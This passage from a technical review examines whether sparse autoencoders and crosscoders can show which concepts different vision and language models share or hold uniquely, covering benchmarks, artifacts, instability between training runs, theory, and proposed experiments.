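Each property can hold for individual images or only in distribution, meaning across the whole image collection. Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show cats. If entry 5 fires on the dogs in one model and on the cats in the other, it fires on half the photographs in both. Consistency then holds in distribution but fails for every photograph. Firing entropy tests this weaker kind of consistency because it compares only the number of firings, while co-firing tests individual patches.

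Translation can succeed without consistency. Suppose two models both represent dogs and grass, and their shared dictionary has three entries, two of which stand for dogs. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the codes could be as follows.

| Entry | Concept in both decoders | Code from model A | Code from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Dog | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Grass | 1 | 1 |

Either code reconstructs "dog plus grass" in either model, so translation is perfect. But counting firings would give one shared concept (grass) and one concept unique to each model, even though the models share both dog and grass.

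This could not happen if different codes always gave different reconstructions. Translation and good self-reconstruction together imply D_j(E_i(x_i)) = x_j = D_j(E_j(x_j)), so the two codes would have to be identical. An overcomplete dictionary does not meet this condition, because many codes with 6,144 entries decode to the same 768 numbers. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives but not all, so only experiments can show how often the problem occurs.

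Dhimoila and colleagues describe how training could produce such a split. The two encoders first learn "dog" independently, A in entry 1 and B in entry 2. The translation loss then trains B's decoder to put a dog vector in entry 1 and A's decoder to put one in entry 2. After that, every reconstruction is already good, so training no longer pushes the encoders to use the same entry. Thasarathan and colleagues' training loop updates each decoder only on codes from its own encoder, so this exact sequence should be rarer there, but their loss does not rule out a split.

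### Measuring the two properties separately

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark, InterVenchA, to test whether something learned from one model's concepts works on another's. To measure consistency, they train a classifier for ImageNet's categories on a few entries of one model's code, then apply its weights to the same entries of the other's code. To measure translation, they combine the dictionary vectors of a few entries into a classifier for one model's activations, then use the same weights to build the other model's classifier from its own vectors. They also delete the entries for certain categories or facial attributes and check whether the other model loses those and keeps the rest. Translation scores also include how well one model's code rebuilds the other's activations.

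They used a supervised transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP, as Thasarathan and colleagues did, but with one vector per image instead of one per patch. A crosscoder, one of the methods they tested, sums all the encoders' outputs into a single code, so it needs every model's activation for an image. Their own method, the Coupled SAE, keeps the encoders separate and adds losses for translation and consistency.

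| Training | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| All three, every image paired | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, combined code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Coupled SAE, 1% of images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

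Separately trained dictionaries list their entries in unrelated orders, so the zero in the top row is not evidence that the models lack common concepts.

Training for translation left consistency low, as expected from the example with two dog entries. The evidence that training for consistency does not produce translation is weaker. In the run with only a consistency loss, the concept tests gave scores of 0 within each model but 0.602 between models. Concepts that fail in their own model are very unlikely to work in another, so one of these figures may be wrong.

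The Coupled SAE's advantage is that it does well on both translation and consistency. It beats the Universal SAE on translation and the crosscoder on consistency by only 0.001 each. The crosscoder's consistency can also be misleading, because its combined code contains information from every model. When Dhimoila and colleagues used each encoder alone, consistency fell to 0. Some encoders may therefore be unable to detect a concept in the crosscoder's code from their own model's activations.

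In the 1% run, training used the correspondence between models for only about 12,000 images and matched only distributions for the rest. With 0.1% of images paired, the scores fell to 0.602 for translation and 0.544 for consistency, and with none paired they fell to 0.143 and 0. Evidently, the distributions of concept values are not enough to determine which concept in DINOv2 corresponds to which in SigLIP. Consistency was higher with 1% pairing than with full pairing, possibly because full pairing harmed the codes. Within a single model, the classifier that uses only a few entries reached an accuracy of 0.32 under full pairing and 0.75 under 1% pairing.

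Eight volunteers, colleagues and relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials to check the benchmark against human judgment. In each trial, they saw the top images for an entry in one model and chose which of two sets of images from another model matched. One set belonged to the same entry and the other to a random entry.

| Entries | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| From dictionaries trained without alignment | 51.7% |
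| Aligned dictionaries, poor transfer between models | 58.6% |
| Aligned dictionaries, good transfer between models | 66.5% |

After adjusting for differences between participants and entries, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for good transfer as for poor transfer, and 2.75 times as high for good transfer as for the unaligned dictionaries. People agree with the benchmark to some extent, but guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so even entries that transferred well often did not look alike.

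### A test with known shared and private concepts

Dhimoila and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which they knew which concepts were shared. They generated activations for two artificial models with 32 concepts each, four of them active at a time, and varied how many concepts the models had in common. They counted a shared concept as recovered only if both autoencoders put it in the same entry. The results below are for 8 shared concepts and 24 private ones per model.

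| Training | Shared concepts recovered | Private concepts recovered | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 2.5% | 100% | 0.994 |
| With consistency | 10% | 100% | 0.994 |
| With translation | 97.5% | 98.8% | 0.847 |
| With distributions matched | 5% | 100% | 0.954 |

Aligning the shared concepts did not erase the private ones, though it made the reconstructions worse. When the models had no concepts in common, training with translation produced no falsely shared entries. But translation worked far better in this test than on the real vision models, probably because the test was easier. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 56 entries for 64 coordinates, so it was not overcomplete, and different codes would normally give different reconstructions.

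The test also shows that a better-than-chance correlation is weak evidence for a shared concept. When the models had all 32 concepts in common and the autoencoders learned from reconstruction alone, about 26 of the 32 entries correlated across the models more strongly than a permutation null allows. But these entries did not represent the same concept in both models. This is probably partly because only four concepts can be active at once, so the presence of one makes the others slightly less likely. With 20,000 examples, even such a weak relationship is detectable.

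### False unique concepts in crosscoders

The best evidence on false unique concepts comes from crosscoders trained on language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after its training for chat. Their crosscoder gives each entry one activation f, which both versions share, and two vectors, d_base and d_chat. The usual measure of whether an entry is unique compares the lengths of these vectors:

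Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

A value near 0.5 means the lengths are similar, and a value of 1 means the base vector is zero. Entries above 0.9 count as "chat-only", and earlier work had suggested that these were concepts introduced by chat training.

Minder and colleagues identify two ways a crosscoder can misclassify concepts as shared or unique. Both come from the L1 penalty, a term in the original crosscoder's loss that adds f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each entry to keep the code sparse.

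*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is present in the base model but weak. Suppose an entry's activation is fixed at 1 and the concept's true vector has length a. The learned vector has the length b that minimises (a − b)² + λb, where λ is the penalty weight, so b = a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. If λ = 0.4 and the concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the learned vectors have lengths 0.8 and 0. The entry therefore looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

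*Latent decoupling* happens when other entries rebuild the concept in the base model. Suppose a concept has length 1 in both versions. One shared entry with an activation of 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate entries, one for each version, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared entry. One common concept can then look like two unique ones, as with the two dog entries.

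To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly chat-only entry explains the base model's activations h_base. They find the scale β that minimises

Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

over the data, and divide it by the scale found in the same way for the chat model. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near 1 means that the concept is equally present in both versions. They then compute the ratio separately for two parts of the activations. A high ratio in the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the part that it did rebuild indicates decoupling.

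The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 entries labelled chat-only. Most failed the check, which required a ratio below 0.2 for shrinkage and below 0.5 for decoupling. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of inputs and puts no penalty on vector length. With BatchTopK, two entries for one concept take up two of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the check.

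They also tested whether the entries affect behaviour. They added chat-only entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the entries with the highest Δ closed 50% of this gap over the opening words of a response, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the high-Δ half did no better than the low-Δ half. Over full responses, though, the part of the activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. The dictionary may therefore omit an important difference between models.

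It is uncertain how far these results carry over to vision transformers, because the two Gemma versions are much more alike than DINOv2 and SigLIP are. Complete shrinkage is unlikely to affect the Universal SAE, which has no penalty on vector length. Decoupling could affect it, because each encoder has its own K places, so storing a concept in one entry for DINOv2 and another for SigLIP takes up no extra places in either encoder. The scaling check would also need to change. It uses a vector from one model to explain the other's activations, which makes sense for two versions of one model but not for models with unrelated coordinates, where a new vector would have to be fitted.

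### Why joint training favours shared concepts

A crosscoder can also report too few unique concepts. Suppose it has room for one more entry. A shared concept would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a concept unique to model A would reduce it by 1.0 in A alone. The joint loss adds the two models' errors, so the shared concept would reduce the loss by 1.2 and the unique one by 1.0. The entry therefore goes to the shared concept, although the unique one would reduce model A's error more.

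Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which were unique to one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the unique concepts later than the shared ones. To counter this, they reserved some dictionary entries for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds model A's activations using only A's reserved entries and the shared ones, and does the same for model B, so training doesn't reward a reserved entry for being useful to the other model. This recovered more of the unique concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were reserved entries that held shared concepts or matched no concept.

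They then compared two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 5% of the entries reserved. To check that an entry was unique, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's to carry the entry's vector across. They added the vector to each model's activations while it generated text, and another language model rated how similar the effects were. Reserved entries received the top score for uniqueness more often than the 500 most one-sided entries for each model in a standard crosscoder. Even those entries were not strictly unique, because their vectors in the other model never had zero length.

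Researchers cannot estimate how much is unique from the share of reserved entries, because they choose the number of entries in advance and training tends to fill those entries whether or not the models differ that much. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the entries identified as unique do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates to check. They also point out that finding a direction in only one model does not mean the other lacks the concept. Zhu and Luo's private dictionaries are a similar remedy for vision transformers, though their training favours the shared dictionary.

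Researchers can also overstate this bias. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two small language models from scratch, one standard and one that sends each word through only part of the network. A standard crosscoder labelled many entries as shared even though their vectors in the two models were nearly at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues take this to mean that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share, but the angle is weak evidence because separately trained models have no common coordinates. Comparing when a concept occurs in each model would be more informative.

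### How much dictionaries differ between training runs

Training a dictionary twice on the same model shows how much dictionaries differ because of the method alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. In a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, 30% appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with an L1 penalty. Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK reduces false unique concepts in crosscoders, but it may also make dictionaries harder to reproduce.

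The same problem occurs in vision models. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes to the training data can greatly change a dictionary, while older methods are more stable but reconstruct the activations less accurately. It therefore requires every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of actual activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, if the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), every dictionary vector has to lie on the line segment between them. Tying the dictionary to the data in this way reduces the instability.

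Instability limits how much agreement between models a study can find. If two dictionaries for the same model match in 30% of their entries, two models with identical concepts would also match in only about 30%. A 24% match between models would then be 80% of the achievable maximum, but a reader without the same-model comparison could conclude that three-quarters of the concepts are unique. The limit depends on the method and on how it scores a match. Same-model scores were 0.84 for Mahner and colleagues' dimensions and 0.585 for Cornet and colleagues' autoencoders.

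An entry that doesn't reappear in another run may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each entry is to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually. But groups of unstable entries spanned a subspace that did reappear. For example, one run might describe a plane by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same plane by (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No direction in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any in the other, so matching single entries would suggest that the runs found different concepts. Comparing the planes would show that they are identical.

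### Whether DINOv2's concepts are directions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* builds a stable dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2 on the usual assumption that concepts are directions, and then questions that assumption. Some of the dictionary's structure does not fit the standard picture of many sparse, nearly orthogonal directions. The paper reports pairs of concepts that point in opposite directions, like the two ends of one scale. It also finds that part of the structure is dense, and that neighbourhoods of activations stay connected after positional information is removed.

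It proposes instead that a concept is a region. An attention head produces a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies within the region those vectors span. The model then adds the outputs of several heads. The possible results form a Minkowski sum, the set of all points made by adding one point from each region. An activation might combine a point in a region of animals, close to "rabbit", with a point in a region of colours, close to "brown". On this view, moving further along the rabbit direction does not always mean "more rabbit", because the activation eventually leaves the region of animals.

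If the region account is right, a dictionary could divide one shared region into several arbitrary concepts. Suppose two models both have a region of fur colours from white to dark brown. An autoencoder might cover it with three entries in one model and five in the other, and one-to-one matching would leave at least two of the five unmatched. Vielhaben and colleagues' objection to straight-line concepts raises the same concern. But the region account is still a hypothesis. The argument from attention covers only part of each layer, because the MLP also changes the activations and need not keep them within such regions.

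Even if concepts are directions, comparing where they fire can be misleading. *Into the Rabbit Hull* finds that, for each ImageNet category, DINOv2 has an important concept that fires on the object and another that fires everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is present. If one model's rabbit concept fires on the rabbit and another model's fires on the surrounding grass, the two will never fire on the same patch, although both depend on the rabbit. A researcher looking at the highlighted patches might also name the second concept "grass".

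Some versions of DINOv2 use extra tokens, called registers, alongside the class token and the patches. Hundreds of concepts fire only on registers, and they describe properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A comparison limited to patches would miss these concepts and could lead to the false conclusion that DINOv2 has no concept for motion blur.

### Checks for a claim of uniqueness

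If a study claims that DINOv2 has a concept for scenes tilted to the left and that SigLIP does not, four checks would make the claim much more credible.

1. **A same-model baseline.** The concept should reappear in new dictionaries trained on DINOv2 and be absent from several trained on SigLIP. If a dictionary captures a concept that a model really has only 30% of the time, five independent dictionaries will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If it captures the concept 90% of the time, two misses in a row have a probability of only 1%.

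2. **A chance level.** The best match among thousands of SigLIP entries will have some similarity to the tilt concept by luck. The researchers should compare it with the best matches under a permutation null. A real best match no higher than these supports the claim. One slightly above them does not refute it, because a large sample makes even trivial correlations exceed chance, so the size of the match matters too.

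3. **A readout test.** A regression should fail to predict the tilt concept from SigLIP's activations on new images but succeed from DINOv2's own. The test should cover several layers and all types of token.

4. **A second method with different assumptions.** Another sparse autoencoder would also assume that concepts are directions. Clustering the patches, or searching directly for images that only DINOv2 places close together, would be a more independent check.

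None of the unique concepts described so far has passed all four checks. DINO's concept for a blue jay's tail comes close, because Kondapaneni and colleagues used a same-model baseline and MAE's activations predicted the concept poorly. But they found it with a single factorisation, after training both models further on bird photographs.

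## Why different training might lead to the same concepts

Some of the overlap between differently trained models remains after correcting for chance. Huh and colleagues propose three factors that push networks towards the same representation: training on many tasks, large model size and a bias towards simple solutions.

### Tasks, size and simplicity

The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations can support all of them. Huh and colleagues count contrastive training and masked autoencoding as each combining many tasks, and ImageNet classification as a narrower task. This predicts that concepts useful for many purposes, such as "animal", will recur across training paradigms.

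However, tasks restrict what information a model holds more than how the model divides it up. A linear readout can do the same tasks whether the model stores "striped" and "furry" separately or as two different mixtures of both. Shared tasks alone are therefore a reason to expect that one model's concepts can be predicted from another's activations, but not that the concepts will match one to one.

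The evidence for task pressure is mixed. Mahner and colleagues found no rise in universality when networks were trained on about 21,000 categories instead of 1,000, though each group had only six networks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from predictors trained on top of different vision models for five simulated control tasks. During training, the representations built on SigLIP and MAE moved towards those built on DINOv2. But the vision models stayed fixed, so their own concepts could not change.

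A larger model is more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one, while two small models may settle on different approximations. Models with the same objective should therefore share more concepts as they grow. Models with different objectives should do so only if those objectives have similar best solutions, which is disputed. The evidence so far does not support the prediction. Universality was almost unrelated to size across 162 models, and larger networks had a smaller fraction of matching neurons. Neither result rules out that larger models share more of their narrow concepts, or more of the concepts that are spread over many neurons.

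The preference for simple solutions most directly affects how a model divides up its information. A simple solution would have one reusable concept for stripes instead of separate ones for zebras, shirts and road crossings. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) gives this idea some theoretical support. It proves that deep linear networks trained on different views of the same data learn the same representation up to rotation and scaling, even if their architectures differ. These networks have no non-linear steps, so the result applies to a vision transformer only as an approximation, for inputs that differ little from one another.

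### The same picture from different internal structure

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that good performance does not guarantee a simple internal structure. They used tiny networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so each network draws a single picture. They could also draw any hidden neuron's activation as a picture to see how the network built up its output.

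Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people's choices steered the evolution of image-drawing networks. They trained the other by gradient descent. The evolved network had something close to one mechanism per concept and kept independent concepts apart. The trained network was "fractured" and "entangled", meaning that it split single concepts into redundant pieces and mixed these with unrelated ones. Changing the evolved network's weights varied meaningful properties of the picture much more cleanly than changing the trained network's weights did.

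*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the analysis on a skull from a version of Picbreeder run by vision-language models instead of people. The network that generated the skull was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat features for opening and closing the eyes or mouth.

If vision transformers are fractured too, one might have a single concept for stripes where another has three partial ones. One-to-one matching would then pair the single concept with at most one of the three, while regression could combine them. But Kumar and colleagues compared evolution with gradient descent, on one picture at a time. All the vision transformers discussed here learned by gradient descent from large image collections, so they may be less fractured, or fractured in similar ways.

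### Common factors behind the observations

Huh and colleagues also give a formal argument. They imagine a world of separate events, each of which has exactly one image and exactly one description. A contrastive learner has to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best solution gives observations a and b the similarity

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

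where P(a, b) is the probability of the pair. If a and b each have probability 0.1 and the pair has probability 0.04, they occur together four times as often as independent events would, and the logarithm is about 1.39. Images and descriptions of the same events have the same probabilities, so both lead to the same similarities. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues worked out similarities between colours from how often the colours occur together in images, and separately from language models. Both gave roughly the layout of colours that people perceive.

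This argument determines how the vectors are arranged, up to a rotation, but does not show that the arrangement is made up of separate concepts. Dhimoila and colleagues assume that it is. They model each observation as x_i = g_i(s), where s is a short list of active factors and each domain has its own generator g_i. They also assume, without deriving it from how models learn, that training recovers the factors up to some transformation T_i. If T_i only reorders or rescales the factors, the concepts match one to one. If it mixes them linearly, a sparse dictionary may still separate them. If it merges two factors into one number, they can no longer be told apart.

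Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, separate what models share from what is their own:

f(X) = A (Z ⊙ M) + noise.

Z lists which attributes an input X has, as ones and zeros, and is the same for every model. M holds the model's weight for each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A contains the model's directions. For a striped cat outdoors, Z might be (1, 1, 0) for "cat", "striped" and "indoors". A classifier might turn this into (0.9, 0.2, 0) and another model into (0.5, 0.6, 0). Both models have the same concepts but weight them differently, so their overall geometry can differ even when they share many nearest neighbours.

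Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse codes from different models were typically more alike than the models' original activations. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. If vision models work the same way, they should share frequent concepts more reliably than rare ones, and some concepts that seem unique to one model may just be poorly learned.

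The formula allows for unique concepts, because a model can give an attribute a weight of zero. But the proofs assume that every model gives at least a minimum positive weight to each attribute an input has. This assumption excludes unique concepts, so the proofs cannot be evidence against them.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to explain why sparse dictionaries would settle on particular concepts. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of M features, and that the features' directions are distinct enough that the sum determines which features are in it.

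Their uniqueness theorem further requires the inputs to include every combination of K features, at varied strengths. Under these conditions, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K features per input, and one with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K for some inputs. An exact dictionary with M entries and K features per input must be the original. Photographs probably don't meet the requirement, since few if any show a violin, a coral reef and a steam train together.

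The recovery theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the activations. It assumes that no feature always accompanies another, that feature strengths vary over their whole range, that K is correct and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Under these assumptions, the dictionary recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of the features it omits. If that constant were 2 and the omitted features had a combined frequency of 5%, the dictionary would recover every feature present in more than 10% of inputs. A larger dictionary omits fewer features, so it recovers rarer ones.

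A third theorem covers hierarchies of concepts, in which "train" is active whenever "steam train" is, and shows that large enough dictionaries recover both. Peng and colleagues suggest that a medium-sized dictionary may use all its entries on specific concepts like "steam train" and have none left for the general concept "train". So if a broad concept appears in CLIP's dictionary but not in DINOv2's, the difference could depend on the size of the dictionaries.

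We can expect differently trained models to share concepts because combined concepts are inefficient. Suppose most zebras in a dataset stand on grass. A single dictionary entry for "zebra on grass" saves space until a zebra appears on sand. Describing that zebra takes the combined entry plus a second one to cancel the grass. The dictionary is then as large as one with separate entries for "zebra" and "grass", but it uses two entries to describe the animal instead of one.

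Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary for the same model. Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their entries, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These tests changed the dictionary's size or training data, but not the model it described.

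Agreement between models also assumes that they all have the same features and differ only in the directions that represent them, which the theorems do not establish. The evidence for this assumption is a comparison of two dictionaries with 131,072 entries each, one from gemini-embedding-2 and one from llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 11,000 entries (8%) matched one to one at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The comparison used only text, so it provides no direct evidence about vision transformers.

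Chance would produce almost none of these matches. At most 128 entries are active for each text, so an average entry is active on about 87,000 of the 89.2 million texts. Two unrelated entries that are each active that often would both be active on about 85 texts, but a correlation of 0.5 requires an overlap of very roughly half of the 87,000. Only entries that are active on a few texts could match by chance.

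But the matched fraction is small. Two Gemini dictionaries trained from different random starts shared 87% of their entries at a size of 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. These figures compare directions instead of activations, and there is no figure for 131,072 entries. The exact ceiling on the matched fraction is therefore unknown, but it is probably well above 8%. As dictionary size increases, the number of matches between the two models rises but the fraction generally falls. This could be because some features are too rare for either dictionary to recover reliably, or because many features exist in only one model.

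### Common data, tasks and test images

Shared concepts could also come from the training images. In photographs of tench, one of the neurons that recurred across networks responded to the angler's hand. Hands appear in these pictures because of how people photograph fish, and a network could learn the association whatever its training objective.

People also choose the tasks that networks learn. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want systems that perform like humans, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also note that human vision evolved to do some of the things we train networks to do, such as recognising objects and separating them from their surroundings. The link between universal dimensions and primate vision may therefore reflect similar tasks rather than a single best description of the world. The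 Taskonomy results fit this explanation. When networks were trained on the same images, object and scene classification produced the most universal dimensions, as we would expect if many of the reference models had also learned to classify.

Bangachev and colleagues point out that similarity also depends on the test images. Each THINGS photograph shows an everyday object, so category is one of the main ways the photographs differ. Any model that represents objects well will therefore seem to share category concepts with others. But on texture photographs, Thasarathan and colleagues' dictionary had an additional group of concepts that fired in only one model.

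Shared architecture may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to architecture and data statistics. CKA is weak evidence about individual concepts, but untrained vision networks also share some dimensions, which suggests that some overlap arises without learning.

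### Information that objectives discard

Some concepts may never converge, however large the models become. Huh and colleagues assume in their proof that observations lose no information. When information is lost, they expect alignment to stop at a limit set by the information the inputs share and by each model's capacity. Vision transformers all receive pixels, so the relevant loss is the information each training objective discards.

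*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a similar point about joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict the representation of one view from another. Its theorem shows that, under idealised conditions, these networks converge only if the same states of the world count as matching pairs for each of them. DINO and CLIP learn from different kinds of pairs, so if the theorem extends to them, more data and parameters alone would not give them the same representation.

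Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with plenty of data, two learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of distances between images but not on the distances themselves. For example, one might place three pairs of images at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and the other might place the same pairs at 1, 4 and 9.

Differences are most likely to last for concepts that one objective penalises and another needs. DINO's loss penalises exact colour information in the outputs it compares, while a masked autoencoder needs exact colour to rebuild pixels. DINO may still retain exact colour in earlier layers.

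### Convergence between models and convergence on reality

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that even complete agreement between models would not show that they had converged on reality. Learning from large datasets might only have led them to develop similar useful structures.

The paper draws on theories in which what an internal state represents depends partly on its function, including how later parts of the system use it and whether that use explains the system's successes and failures. Suppose a concept responds to tench and to the hands holding them. If later layers use it to recognise fish, and hands without fish cause mistakes, we have reason to say that it represents fish and responds to hands in error. Similarity scores cannot provide this evidence, but Kondapaneni and colleagues' replacement test provides part of it for one of the two models.

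This objection is compatible with models sharing concepts. It is also weak against the modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on a common statistical description of their data. But on that reading, the description includes shared habits of photography, and the hypothesis is harder to distinguish from the explanation based on common training images.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

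Existing models differ in too many ways at once to decide between these explanations. More controlled experiments could separate them.

| Experiment | Result favouring a common solution | Result favouring another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Train each paradigm on several very different image collections, then test all the models on a new one | The same concepts recur across collections | Concepts recur mainly among models with the same training images |
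| Keep the images fixed and train on tasks that people have no use for | Familiar object concepts still appear | They appear only with tasks that people care about |
| Test existing models on textures, aerial photographs and cluttered scenes | The shared fraction stays about the same | It falls sharply, so object-centred test images inflated it |
| Enlarge the models while keeping images and objectives fixed | Sharing grows between objectives | Sharing grows only within each objective |

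The experiments that involve training would need several runs per condition to separate the effects of objectives and images from chance. The last experiment should also include concepts such as exact colour, on which DINO's and MAE's objectives conflict, because models that reached a common solution would have to agree on those concepts too.
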